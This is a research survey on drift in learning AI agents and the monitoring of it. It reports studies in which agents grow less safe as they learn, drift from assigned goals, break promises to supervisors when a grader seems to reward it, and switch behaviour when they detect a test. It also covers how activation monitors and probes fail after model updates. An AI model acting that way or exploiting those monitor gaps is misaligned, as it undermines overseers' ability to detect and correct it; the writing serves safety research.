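*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares learning through changes to an agent's weights with learning through records kept in its context. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 109 tasks from four environments. The tasks in each environment shared something the agent could learn, such as the layout of a code repository or a database. The researchers scored each task before the agent could learn from it. Average success was 28.8% without learning, 37.0%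 with reinforcement learning on the weights, 49.4% with records of past attempts in the context, and 51.6% with both. Self-distillation, which trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen extra feedback, gave 27.1% on its own, slightly below the average without learning.

Agents with past attempts in their context began to lose some useful habits. When the task was to repair a database query, they increasingly submitted an answer without running any query first, although their average success on these tasks rose from 28.5% to 32.7%. In the last task of one run, the original agent ran a query in all 16 attempts, while the agent with past attempts never did. Every attempt by both agents failed, so the difference would be visible in a log of tool calls but not in a record of results. When the researchers added reinforcement learning, the agent started to run queries again later in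 the sequence.

### Representational drift

A change in an agent's weights may not show even in a full log of its tool calls. Neuroscientists found a similar problem in animals when they imaged the same neurons for weeks or months. The neurons' responses to a familiar place or smell gradually changed, although the animals behaved as before. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines representational drift as a change in how a network represents a task without a change in performance on that task. The change must also accumulate, which excludes fluctuations that soon reverse. If performance changes as well, the network is learning or forgetting.

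Their review covers evidence of such drift in rodents, monkeys, songbirds, humans and zebrafish. Drift tends to be fastest in the hippocampus, which stores new experiences quickly, and slower in areas close to sensory input or motor output. Some representations barely drift, such as those in bats that fly fixed routes. Even where single neurons change a lot, the information readable from a large population of them often stays fairly stable.

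A small artificial network shows how this is possible. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, analysed a network that computes

$$h = Ux, \qquad \hat{y} = Wh.$$

The matrix $U$ turns the input $x$ into an internal representation $h$, and $W$ turns $h$ into the output. For any invertible matrix $Q$, the weights $WQ$ and $Q^{-1}U$ give the same output as $W$ and $U$, because $WQQ^{-1}U = WU$. The model's training penalises large weights, so only rotations of $h$ leave both the output and the penalty unchanged.

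Suppose the network has to reproduce its input, which is $(1, 0)$ for an invoice and $(0, 1)$ for a contract. Ignoring the small effect of the penalty, one solution is for both matrices to leave their input unchanged. If the representation then rotates by 60 degrees, the invoice becomes $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the contract $(-0.87, 0.5)$, but $W$ rotates them back, so the output is the same as before for every input.

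Learning moves the network among such solutions by chance. Each update uses a single example, so it pushes the weights slightly off the set of best solutions. Later updates correct this, because being off the set raises the average error. But an update can also move the weights along the set, where the average error stays the same, and nothing pulls them back. These movements add up to a random walk. If $\tilde\theta_n$ is the nearest best solution after $n$ updates, then as long as the total movement is small,

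$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta_n - \tilde\theta_0 \rVert^2 \approx 2n \operatorname{tr} D,$$

where $D$ measures how far one update typically moves the weights along the set. A hundred times as many updates therefore take the network about ten times as far. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also found that the representation of a frequently seen input drifts more slowly, as experiments on smell had found in animals.

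The noise in this model exists only because the penalty and the examples push the weights in slightly different directions. Without the penalty, the network could fit every example exactly, the updates would shrink to zero and the drift would stop. This kind of drift also cannot happen in an agent whose weights stay fixed, as they do in most current agents.

### How the learning rule affects drift

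Agents that update their weights have to learn new tasks without losing old ones. Van der Veldt and colleagues argue that representational drift is a by-product of doing both well, and that it can occur only under learning rules that don't explicitly prevent weights from changing. They also describe conflicting evidence. One study suggests that learning additional tasks speeds up drift in artificial networks, while another found that exposure to new environments slowed it in mice.

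Si and Qin (2026) tested several learning rules in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*. They trained image classifiers on a sequence of tasks and, after each task, measured how the classifiers represented a fixed set of images from the first task.

| Learning rule | Old tasks | New tasks | Representation of the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on each task in turn | Quickly forgotten | Learned | Changed, along with performance |
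| Replay, which mixes in stored examples from earlier tasks | Best retained | Learned | Drifted steadily |
| Functional distillation, which holds the network's outputs in place | Partly retained | Learned | Drifted at an intermediate rate |
| Strong anchoring of important weights | Nearly frozen network | Learned poorly | Hardly changed |

They also trained a recurrent network, which processes inputs over time, on 18 tasks modelled on psychology experiments. With replay, almost every accuracy score stayed at 95% or above throughout. But the correlation between the network's early and late activity on the same task fell to 0.59 by the end, and fell to about 0.43 on a measure of how each unit's activity varied over time.

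Si and Qin then combined replay with a penalty on changes to the first task's representation. A stronger penalty reduced drift but made the image classifier worse at learning new tasks. Other kinds of anchoring might impair learning less, but the result is a reason not to require that an agent's internal representations never change. A large change in representation is also weak evidence of a fault, since the rule that retained old tasks best produced large changes too.

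### When drift in representations matters

Representational drift is harmless to users if the rest of the network compensates for it on every input, as $W$ does in the invoice example. Stable performance on known tasks shows this only for those tasks. Suppose a network computes $x_1 + cx_2$, and $x_2$ has been zero in every input so far. An update made for some other purpose could then change $c$ to any value unnoticed, because $c$ has no effect on the output for such inputs. An input with a nonzero $x_2$, such as a request from a new kind of customer, is a trigger condition because its output depends on $c$.

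Harmless drift can also cause problems if something outside the network reads the representation. A monitor trained to recognise invoices by the first number in $h$ would have read 1 before the rotation and 0.5 after it, even though the network still handled invoices correctly.

### Agents that become less safe as they learn

Self-evolving agents use their experience to change their own memory, tools, instructions or weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested whether this made them less safe. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on real software bugs for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. Before it learned these strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. Afterwards it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused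 nor succeeded on the remaining quarter. Telling it to treat the strategies as references and not as rules raised refusals to only 66.9%.

In another experiment, a search procedure ran for 20 rounds to improve the sequence of steps an agent followed when writing code. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the winning sequence looks reasonable. It generated three solutions independently and then selected one. The selection step tended to favour more detailed solutions, which could be more dangerous when the request was harmful.

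These two experiments mainly compare safety, so they don't establish how much the coding agent's ordinary success changed after it learned its strategies. For the sequence of steps, the researchers chose the version with the best score on HumanEval, a standard coding test. Anyone who looked only at that score would have preferred the less safe version.

Shao and colleagues also followed some agents over time. When models were trained on data they had generated, their safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, even though the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a simulated customer-service job, the safety of an agent that learned through memory instead held steady and then collapsed at round 60. A few rounds earlier, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which taught it to associate refunds with good ratings. The researchers used only ten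 test questions at each point, so the exact size of the collapse is uncertain, but its cause is fairly clear from the log.

### Harmless lessons, harmful results

Zhao and colleagues tested whether learning from even harmless tasks could make an agent less safe. They let agents built on seven models learn from ordinary web or household tasks, then tested them on harmful ones. After learning, the agents carried out more harmful tasks on all three safety tests, whichever model they were built on.

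One possible explanation is that the lessons simply made the context longer. To check this, the researchers replaced the lessons with extra text of the same average length in the system instructions. For the five models in this comparison, the table gives the percentage of harmful browser tasks that the agents carried out.

| Model | Before learning | With lessons | With extra wording instead |
|---|---|---|---|
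| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The rise for Claude in the browser test amounts to only five of the 100 tasks, which could be chance if taken alone. But the results agree across models and tests, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result. Retrieving more lessons at once also made the agents less safe, although each lesson was harmless.

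In one case, the task was to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. The retrieved lessons covered activating key components, locating objects and breaking tasks into steps, but not when to refuse a task. The agent followed this advice, which is good for most household tasks, and planned to put the lit candle in the cabinet.

Some of the increase in unsafe responses reflects greater ability rather than less caution. Annotators examined cases where the lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18–39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lessons had mainly helped the agent write its plan in the right format. These agents might have attempted the harmful task before but failed because of formatting errors. In the browser cases, the share was 0–17%.

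In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues had agents also store experience from 50 harmful tasks. When these memories included refusals, the agents carried out fewer harmful tasks but also completed fewer harmless ones. An operator who corrects for the loss of safety may therefore see the usual performance score fall. Because the evidence on ordinary task success comes from this experiment, it doesn't show whether success changed in the agents that had learned only from harmless tasks.

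### An agent and its twin

In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of result for the same agents. Their benchmark simulates a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 task sequences, the assistant first works on ordinary tasks and may change its instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then switch off learning and compare the assistant with a copy that never learned.

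The learning agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks and their twins 35.7%. The learning agents also failed the safety criteria in 316 of 720 tests. The twins failed none of these tests because the researchers had searched for ones that the twin would pass and the learning agent would fail. Across all the candidate tests tried in that search, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the twins 833 (24%). This second comparison is a better guide to how much learning increased the risk, though it may still overstate the increase because the search was aimed at finding failures.

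The failures often came from a change that had been useful in its original setting. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only when an option was switched on, though it should have removed them by default. The tool worked well for its original task but later exposed private information. Changes to tools led to failures in 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory procedures.

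Written reasoning revealed many of these problems. For Kimi K2.5, a monitor that read the agent's reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55% of harmful outputs when the agent had changed its tools, because the reasoning could look harmless even when the tool's code was at fault.

All of this drift was visible in replies and tool calls as soon as someone gave the agents a suitable task. It did not show up in the usual measure of success, which in SEABench improved overall while safety got worse.

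### Reading weights and activations

A developer with access to the model itself can check it for changes without waiting for a trigger condition. The simplest check is a checksum, a short code that a program computes from a file. If even one weight changes, a cryptographic checksum will in practice no longer match the approved value, so it can reveal a changed or substituted model. The check must cover any adapters and the copy of the model that is actually running. However, a checksum doesn't show what a change does. For an agent that is supposed to update its weights every night, it can do little more than confirm that the latest version is the one somebody approved. It would also have missed everything that Zhao and colleagues found, because their agents' weights never changed.

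Comparing two versions of the weights gives more detail, but the size of the difference is a poor guide to its effect. In the invoice example, the rotation changes $U$ by an amount as large as $U$ itself but doesn't affect any output. In the example with $x_1 + cx_2$, changing a single number could cause harm. Researchers therefore look for particular patterns of change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes preliminary evidence from Fierro and Roger that changed weights can directly reveal emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

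Activations are closer to behaviour, because they depend on the input as well as the weights. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and raises an alarm if the result reaches a threshold:

$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b, \qquad \text{alarm if } s(x) \ge T.$$

Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. Similarly, a persona vector is the direction in the activations that best separates responses with a character trait from responses without it. A monitor can track how far a model moves in that direction during training.

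*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked seven such directions in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers tested their monitors on 468 saved versions of models trained on three datasets not used to build the monitors. The monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and raised false alarms for 2.0% of the safe ones. Harmless training could also move a model a long way along these directions, so the researchers needed the pattern across all seven to tell dangerous versions from safe ones.

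These results are good, but they concern models that became dangerous through training on particular kinds of data. Nobody has shown that the same error rates apply to an agent that changes slowly through ordinary work. Even if they do apply, an operator who checked a safe agent after every nightly update would get about seven false alarms a year.

Internal measurements don't always give an earlier warning. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the monitor built by Nghiem and colleagues first detects a significant change at roughly the stage of training when tests of the model's answers begin to reveal misalignment. The evidence from a different method, CANARY, is more encouraging. Its developer, Parekh, claims that it detects harmful training data from changes in internal state, and that the output shows no visible trace of this data when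 it makes up less than 7.5% of the total. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, found that activations could reliably distinguish models that exploit flaws in their scoring from models that don't, often early in a response. Such a signal could let the harness stop an action before the agent takes it, but this is different from noticing drift weeks in advance.

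### When the probe goes stale

A probe built for the old representation can fail when the representation rotates, even though the network's outputs stay the same. For example, the invoice probe reads the first number in $h$, and we can set its alarm threshold at 0.7. At first it gives 1 for an invoice and 0 for a contract. After a rotation of 60 degrees, it gives 0.5 and $-0.87$. The invoice still scores higher, but it no longer reaches the threshold, so the probe misses it. After 150 degrees, the scores are $-0.87$ and $-0.5$, so the contract scores higher than the invoice.

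Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how often this happens in language models. Duan trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that the model should refuse, then kept the probes fixed while the models went through various updates. The results cover 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and training sample. A drop is large if the probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05, and a probe is unusable if its AUC ended below 0.70.

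| Update | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, which stores or computes the model's numbers less precisely | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | 43% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning an already quantized model | 54% | 13.75% |

Across all updates, probes for personal information had large drops in performance in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for refusal probes. Training a new probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the model usually still represented the information, but in a different direction.

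Duan also found a way to repair probes without new labels, by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, by the fairly lenient standard that a probe recover half its lost AUC or exceed 0.70. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a similar success in nine cases of continued training. A rotation alone recovered only about half the loss in those cases, so real networks change in more complicated ways than the two-layer example.

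Other updates do less damage to probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) presents evidence that probes can keep working on a model's successors even after the representations have rotated. The damage also depends on where in the text a probe is applied. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes that read the words of a text could be moved between earlier and later versions of a model with little loss. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained on the later version worked less well than probes had on the earlier one, on at least one set of texts in four of six model families. Fitting a new probe may therefore not restore everything the old one could detect.

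AUC can also miss a serious failure, because it measures only whether harmful inputs score higher than harmless ones, while a deployed monitor also needs a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and by Duan's criteria none of the probes had gone stale.

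If the probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a modest upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations in every score raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 15%. The ranking stays the same because the scores for harmful prompts rise by the same amount. A downward shift is more dangerous because the probe then misses harmful prompts, and the only visible change is fewer alarms than usual.

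Shire and Kim's remedy is to keep a set of harmless prompts, run them through the updated model and choose a new threshold that again flags 1% of them. This restored the false-alarm rate in all nine cases in the first part of their study. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones preserved the ranking, but the more flexible of two mapping methods left the false-alarm rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. An operator who uses Duan's repair should therefore also check the threshold.

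The same repair could defeat a monitor that uses persona vectors. Such a monitor measures movement in the direction of a trait, and the repair is designed to undo movement between the old and new activations. If the map can shift all the activations by a constant amount, it will remove the average movement on the prompts used to fit it, including any that reflects a real change in the trait. To tell whether the trait has changed or only its representation, the developer needs fresh examples of the updated model's behaviour, with labels that don't come from the old probe.

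## Changes in the agent's goals

To detect a change in an agent's goal, someone first has to work out what the goal was. No file or component holds it, so they have to infer it, usually from the agent's behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a complex system as a rational agent with goals whenever this gives useful predictions, an approach he called the intentional stance. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) adopts this approach and makes no claims about the internal states of the agents tested. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a formal version, which posits a utility function (a score for each possible outcome) and measures how well that function predicts the agent's behaviour.

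### Two goals behind the same purchases

If a goal is whatever best predicts an agent's actions, two goals that predict the same actions fit the record equally well. Suppose an agent buys one of two stocks each quarter and scores each stock by

$$U = \text{return} - w \cdot \text{emissions},$$

where $w$ is how much it cares about emissions. With $w = 0$ it pursues only profit, and with $w = 5$ it cares strongly about the environment.

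| Quarter | Cleaner stock | Dirtier stock | Purchase if $w = 0$ | Purchase if $w = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solar: return 9, emissions 1 | Oil: return 4, emissions 6 | Solar | Solar |
| 2 | Wind: return 7, emissions 1 | Coal: return 3, emissions 8 | Wind | Wind |
| 3 | Hydro: return 6, emissions 1 | Gas: return 5, emissions 4 | Hydro | Hydro |
| 4 | Solar: return 3, emissions 1 | Oil: return 8, emissions 6 | Oil | Solar |

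In the first three quarters the cleaner stock also earns more, so the purchases provide no evidence about $w$. If $w$ fell from 5 to 0 after the first quarter, the monitor could not detect the change until the fourth, and even then it could not tell from the purchases when $w$ fell. The fourth quarter is a trigger condition. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which studies agents that learn a substitute for the intended goal, calls such situations "distinguishing levels".

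One trigger condition reveals only part of the agent's goal. In the fourth quarter, the agent buys solar if $3 - w > 8 - 6w$, which means $w > 1$. That purchase would rule out an agent that cares only about profit, but a drift from $w = 5$ to $w = 2$ would go undetected until the agent faced a choice with a threshold between those two values.

Even if the monitor knew the agent's choices in every situation, some ambiguity about its goals would remain. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem by Magnac and Thesmar showing that, when an agent's environment and discount rate are known, two reward functions that lead to the same choice probabilities can differ only by a "potential", a quantity that depends on the state alone. For example, if a delivery agent receives a bonus on entering a depot and later loses just enough reward to cancel it after discounting,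 the bonus gives it no reason to visit the depot more or less often. This ambiguity doesn't affect what the agent does in that environment, so a monitor has more reason to worry about the situations it hasn't seen.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes the more sceptical view that networks don't encode goals directly. In its experiment, classifiers trained on the raw weights of up to 1,000 small linear networks failed to identify which of two tasks each network had been trained on. But networks trained separately can reach the same solution with very different weights. A developer looking for drift has an easier problem, because it can compare successive versions of one model. The persona-vector monitors did this with some success for broad traits, but nobody has shown that it works for a goal as specific as $w$.

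### Agents under pressure to change goals

Arike and colleagues avoided hidden drift by making every investment a choice between two goals. Their agents manage the portfolio of a fictional firm, Apex Capital, in a simulation where each step is one quarter. The system prompt sets a goal, such as minimising the portfolio companies' emissions. Every stock suits either that goal or a competing one, such as maximising profit. News articles and emails from stakeholders then push the agent towards the competing goal but never instruct it to switch.

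To measure drift, the researchers compared each run with a baseline run without pressure:

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks suited to its assigned goal in the baseline run, and $\phi_e$ is the same share under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

The experiment covered four models from 2024, with 20 random seeds each: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All four drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Drift fell significantly for every model when the prompt added that the stated goal was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other.

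In another setting, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a target and then go back to minimising emissions. Agents found it harder to return to a goal after such a detour, and they drifted more the longer the profit phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the wrong stocks no more than in its baseline, even after 64 quarters and over 90,000 tokens.

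The agents drifted more by failing to act than by acting wrongly. Claude 3.5 Haiku's purchases stayed close to its assigned goal when nobody pressured it, but the longer it had previously spent pursuing profit, the more of its old profit-making stocks it failed to sell. A monitor that logs only trades could easily miss these failures because they leave no entry.

The researchers tested two explanations for why a long detour caused drift. The first was the distance alone between the system prompt and the current step, but most drift scores fell sharply when the researchers replaced the profit phase with a message of equal length that repeated a single token. The second was that agents imitate the pattern of their own earlier actions. When the researchers replaced those actions with random strings, drift scores rose with the number of such examples, and the models that had drifted most before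 tended to do so again. However, most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. The test is also weak because an agent that copies random strings can't call its trading tools, so it gets a high drift score without having adopted any other goal.

### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the agents to maximise profit and scored the portfolio each quarter from 0 (entirely in profitable stocks) to 1 (entirely in low-emission ones). Every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed at zero for all 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations.

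The newer models then received a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and managed the portfolio for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually recognised the right goal but struggled to bring the portfolio back in line with it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the history also included 32 quarters spent pursuing another goal.

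A model can resist pressure in a direct test and still drift when it takes over another agent's work. This matters when an operator upgrades the model behind a long-running agent, because the new model inherits the old one's context. Testing whether a model obeys its system prompt doesn't predict the problem either. When the system prompt and the user gave contradictory goals, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more reliably than any model outside the GPT-5 family, but it was among the quickest to adopt inherited drift.

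An agent's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then edited the system prompt to require low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, so someone who read only the edited prompt would have wrongly concluded that these agents were minimising emissions.

These results depend heavily on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank insured patients first despite pressure to rank by medical need, most models recovered fully from an inherited history. The researchers suggest that this task was simpler. The choice of goals may also matter. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that when two values conflicted, coding agents drifted more in one direction than the other. It lists the agent's own values, outside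 pressure and accumulated context as likely factors.

All these experiments measure drift that is already visible in the agent's actions. They force a choice between goals at almost every step, so they can't show how often an agent's goal changes while the old and new goals still lead to the same actions.

### Creating a conflict between goals

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies two goals that almost always lead to the same behavior. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

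The researchers created a conflict by changing what the model believes. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, which describe the grader as preferring one style of code and users as preferring the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so neither copy can simply imitate them. The measure is

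$$\Delta = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is how often the model's code has feature $f$. In the first term the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers its opposite, and in the second term they swap. A model that follows the grader gives a positive gap, and one that follows the other party gives a negative gap.

If only the belief about the grader were changed, a model that adopted the grader's preferred style might still be trying to please users, because it may infer that users like the style too. In preliminary tests, models trained to please one party shifted about equally whichever party's preference the documents described. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences rules out this explanation.

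The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, while the way they handled conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. In the clearest example, which concerns honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a tool it needs to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

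| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the grader seemed to reward honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one. If a monitor had tested only this situation, training would have appeared to make the model more honest. The other column shows that the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what the grader seemed to reward.

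The conflict reveals the hidden difference because a model that follows the grader acts differently on the new belief than a model that follows its developers. The method lets investigators produce a trigger condition instead of waiting for one, but they need some idea of which two goals to set against each other.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose goals they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party for all three on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original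 model.

The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. A model that shows no gap may also have failed to absorb the documents. The method requires permission to fine-tune copies of the model, which goes beyond observing outputs. Describing the conflict in a prompt instead is less reliable. In one example, a reward-seeking model recognised a test and gave the answer a monitor would hope for, deciding to side with users because it expected graders to reward that.

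### A theorem about behavioural tests

Models that recognise tests are central to *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026). The paper examines whether a behavioural test can identify an "alignment hypothesis" $\theta$, an account of how an agent behaves in every possible situation. That behaviour may result from the agent's goals, for instance. An evaluation $E$ can produce only a finite set of interaction histories, $\mathcal{H}_E$. The agent chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$, where $h$ is the history so far and $z$ is any cue about whether this is a test. Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under $E$ if they give every possible test result the same probability.

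The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour only on $\mathcal{H}_E$.
- The possible hypotheses include some in which the agent's behaviour depends on $z$.
- Two different hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, agree on everything in $\mathcal{H}_E$ but differ elsewhere.

It concludes that no test following $E$ can distinguish $\theta$ from $\theta'$. To prove this, take a history $h_t$ of $t$ steps. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the evaluator gives the $i$-th input after what came before, and $p_i(z)$ the probability that the agent responds with the recorded action when the cue is $z$. The probability of the whole history is then

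$$P_\theta(h_t) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,q_1\, p_1(z) \cdot q_2\, p_2(z) \cdots q_t\, p_t(z)\,\big],$$

an average over the cues that the evaluation may contain. The evaluator determines each $q_i$, and the two hypotheses give the same $p_i(z)$ throughout the test. Every factor is therefore equal, and so are the probabilities of all results.

The last assumption, that there are two hypotheses the test cannot separate, nearly contains the conclusion. The proof doesn't need the agent to use the cue. In the stock example, a test confined to the first three quarters can't distinguish the two goals, although neither agent knows it is being tested. The cue matters because it can make a larger test useless. If the agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, adding the fourth quarter won't help, because the absence of the cue is part of the trigger condition.

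An experiment by Santos-Grueiro bears on whether a real model could satisfy these assumptions. He trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to output a "refuse" label when the system prompt announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when it announced deployment. On new requests with the system prompts used in training, the model chose the right label every time. This shows that an ordinary language model can learn such a switch from about 1,500 examples. But he trained the model on the switch directly, so the experiment doesn't show how often a switch would arise from ordinary training or from months of use. He therefore goes too far in also taking the result as evidence that training doesn't naturally exclude such behaviour.

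The switch was also fragile. When he reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. Half of the reworded prompts announced an evaluation, and in those 1,440 cases the model refused 458 times, produced malformed output 982 times and never complied. An evaluator who tried different wordings would have found a strange and unreliable model and had good reason to investigate, but would not have seen the behaviour the model had learned for deployment.

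Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much an agent's behaviour can differ between tests and deployment:

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z; \mathbf{R})}.$$

$V$ is the largest difference, between tests and real work, in the probability of any set of actions, and $I(Z; \mathbf{R})$ is how much information the agent's observations contain about whether it is in a test. If the observations contain 0.005 nats of this information, the probability of any set of actions differs by at most 10 percentage points. Making tests resemble real work therefore helps. But a small average difference can still matter a great deal. If a trigger condition occurs in one in a thousand real tasks and never in tests that are otherwise identical, $V$ is at most 0.001, but that one task could be the largest payment of the year.

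The theorem implies that tests cannot identify one hypothesis with certainty, but they can still eliminate many others. If a changed goal would show in one task in a hundred, the chance of seeing no sign of it in 500 independent tasks is about 0.7%. Santos-Grueiro writes that behavioural evaluation "remains an indispensable tool" for assessing capabilities and filtering out clearly incompetent systems, but he objects to treating a passed test as proof of how an agent will behave outside it.

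### Asking the agent

A monitor could also ask the agent what its goal is. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes the general difficulty with such questions. In its example, a model predicts what a camera will show. The model may have information that someone has tampered with the camera, even though the picture looks fine, and the problem is to train it to report this.

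Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, distinguish truthful answers, which are correct, from honest answers, which give what the agent considers most probable. Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether code is correct, and reward it when it agrees with them. The model may learn to report its own judgement, or it may learn to predict what the engineers will say. If the engineers make no mistakes during training, both strategies earn full reward. The two strategies give different answers later, on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineers to find.

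The main theorem applies to training that depends only on the agent's behaviour and does not favour any agent over an equally capable one. Such training may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's answers instead of answering honestly. This can happen even if the evaluator was always right during training, provided that the evaluator would be wrong in some other situation. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that remains optimal under all changes of circumstances will be dishonest.

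These theorems concern facts about the agent's environment, but questions about its goals raise a similar problem. If a developer asks an agent whether it still has its original goal, the developer can usually judge the answer only by the agent's behaviour. An agent whose goal has changed without any visible effect would earn approval by answering yes. The main theorem shows only that this kind of training can't guarantee honesty. An agent's answers may still be true, and real training may favour honest agents for other reasons. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use an agent's internal state.

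Experiments on self-report have given mixed results. Arike and colleagues asked their agents to state their goal at the end of the simulation, and the answers closely matched the measured drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. But these agents had their own trades in context, so they could have inferred the answer from the same record the monitor used. Menon and colleagues found that, with a less explicit system prompt, agents often wrote messages that fitted their assigned goal while their portfolios drifted away from it.

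Asking an agent about its goals is more useful if the model has access to its own state that an outside observer lacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for such access as mixed. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this access more directly by inserting representations of known concepts into a model's activations and asking the model about them. It reports that models could sometimes describe their internal states accurately, but may also make such descriptions up.

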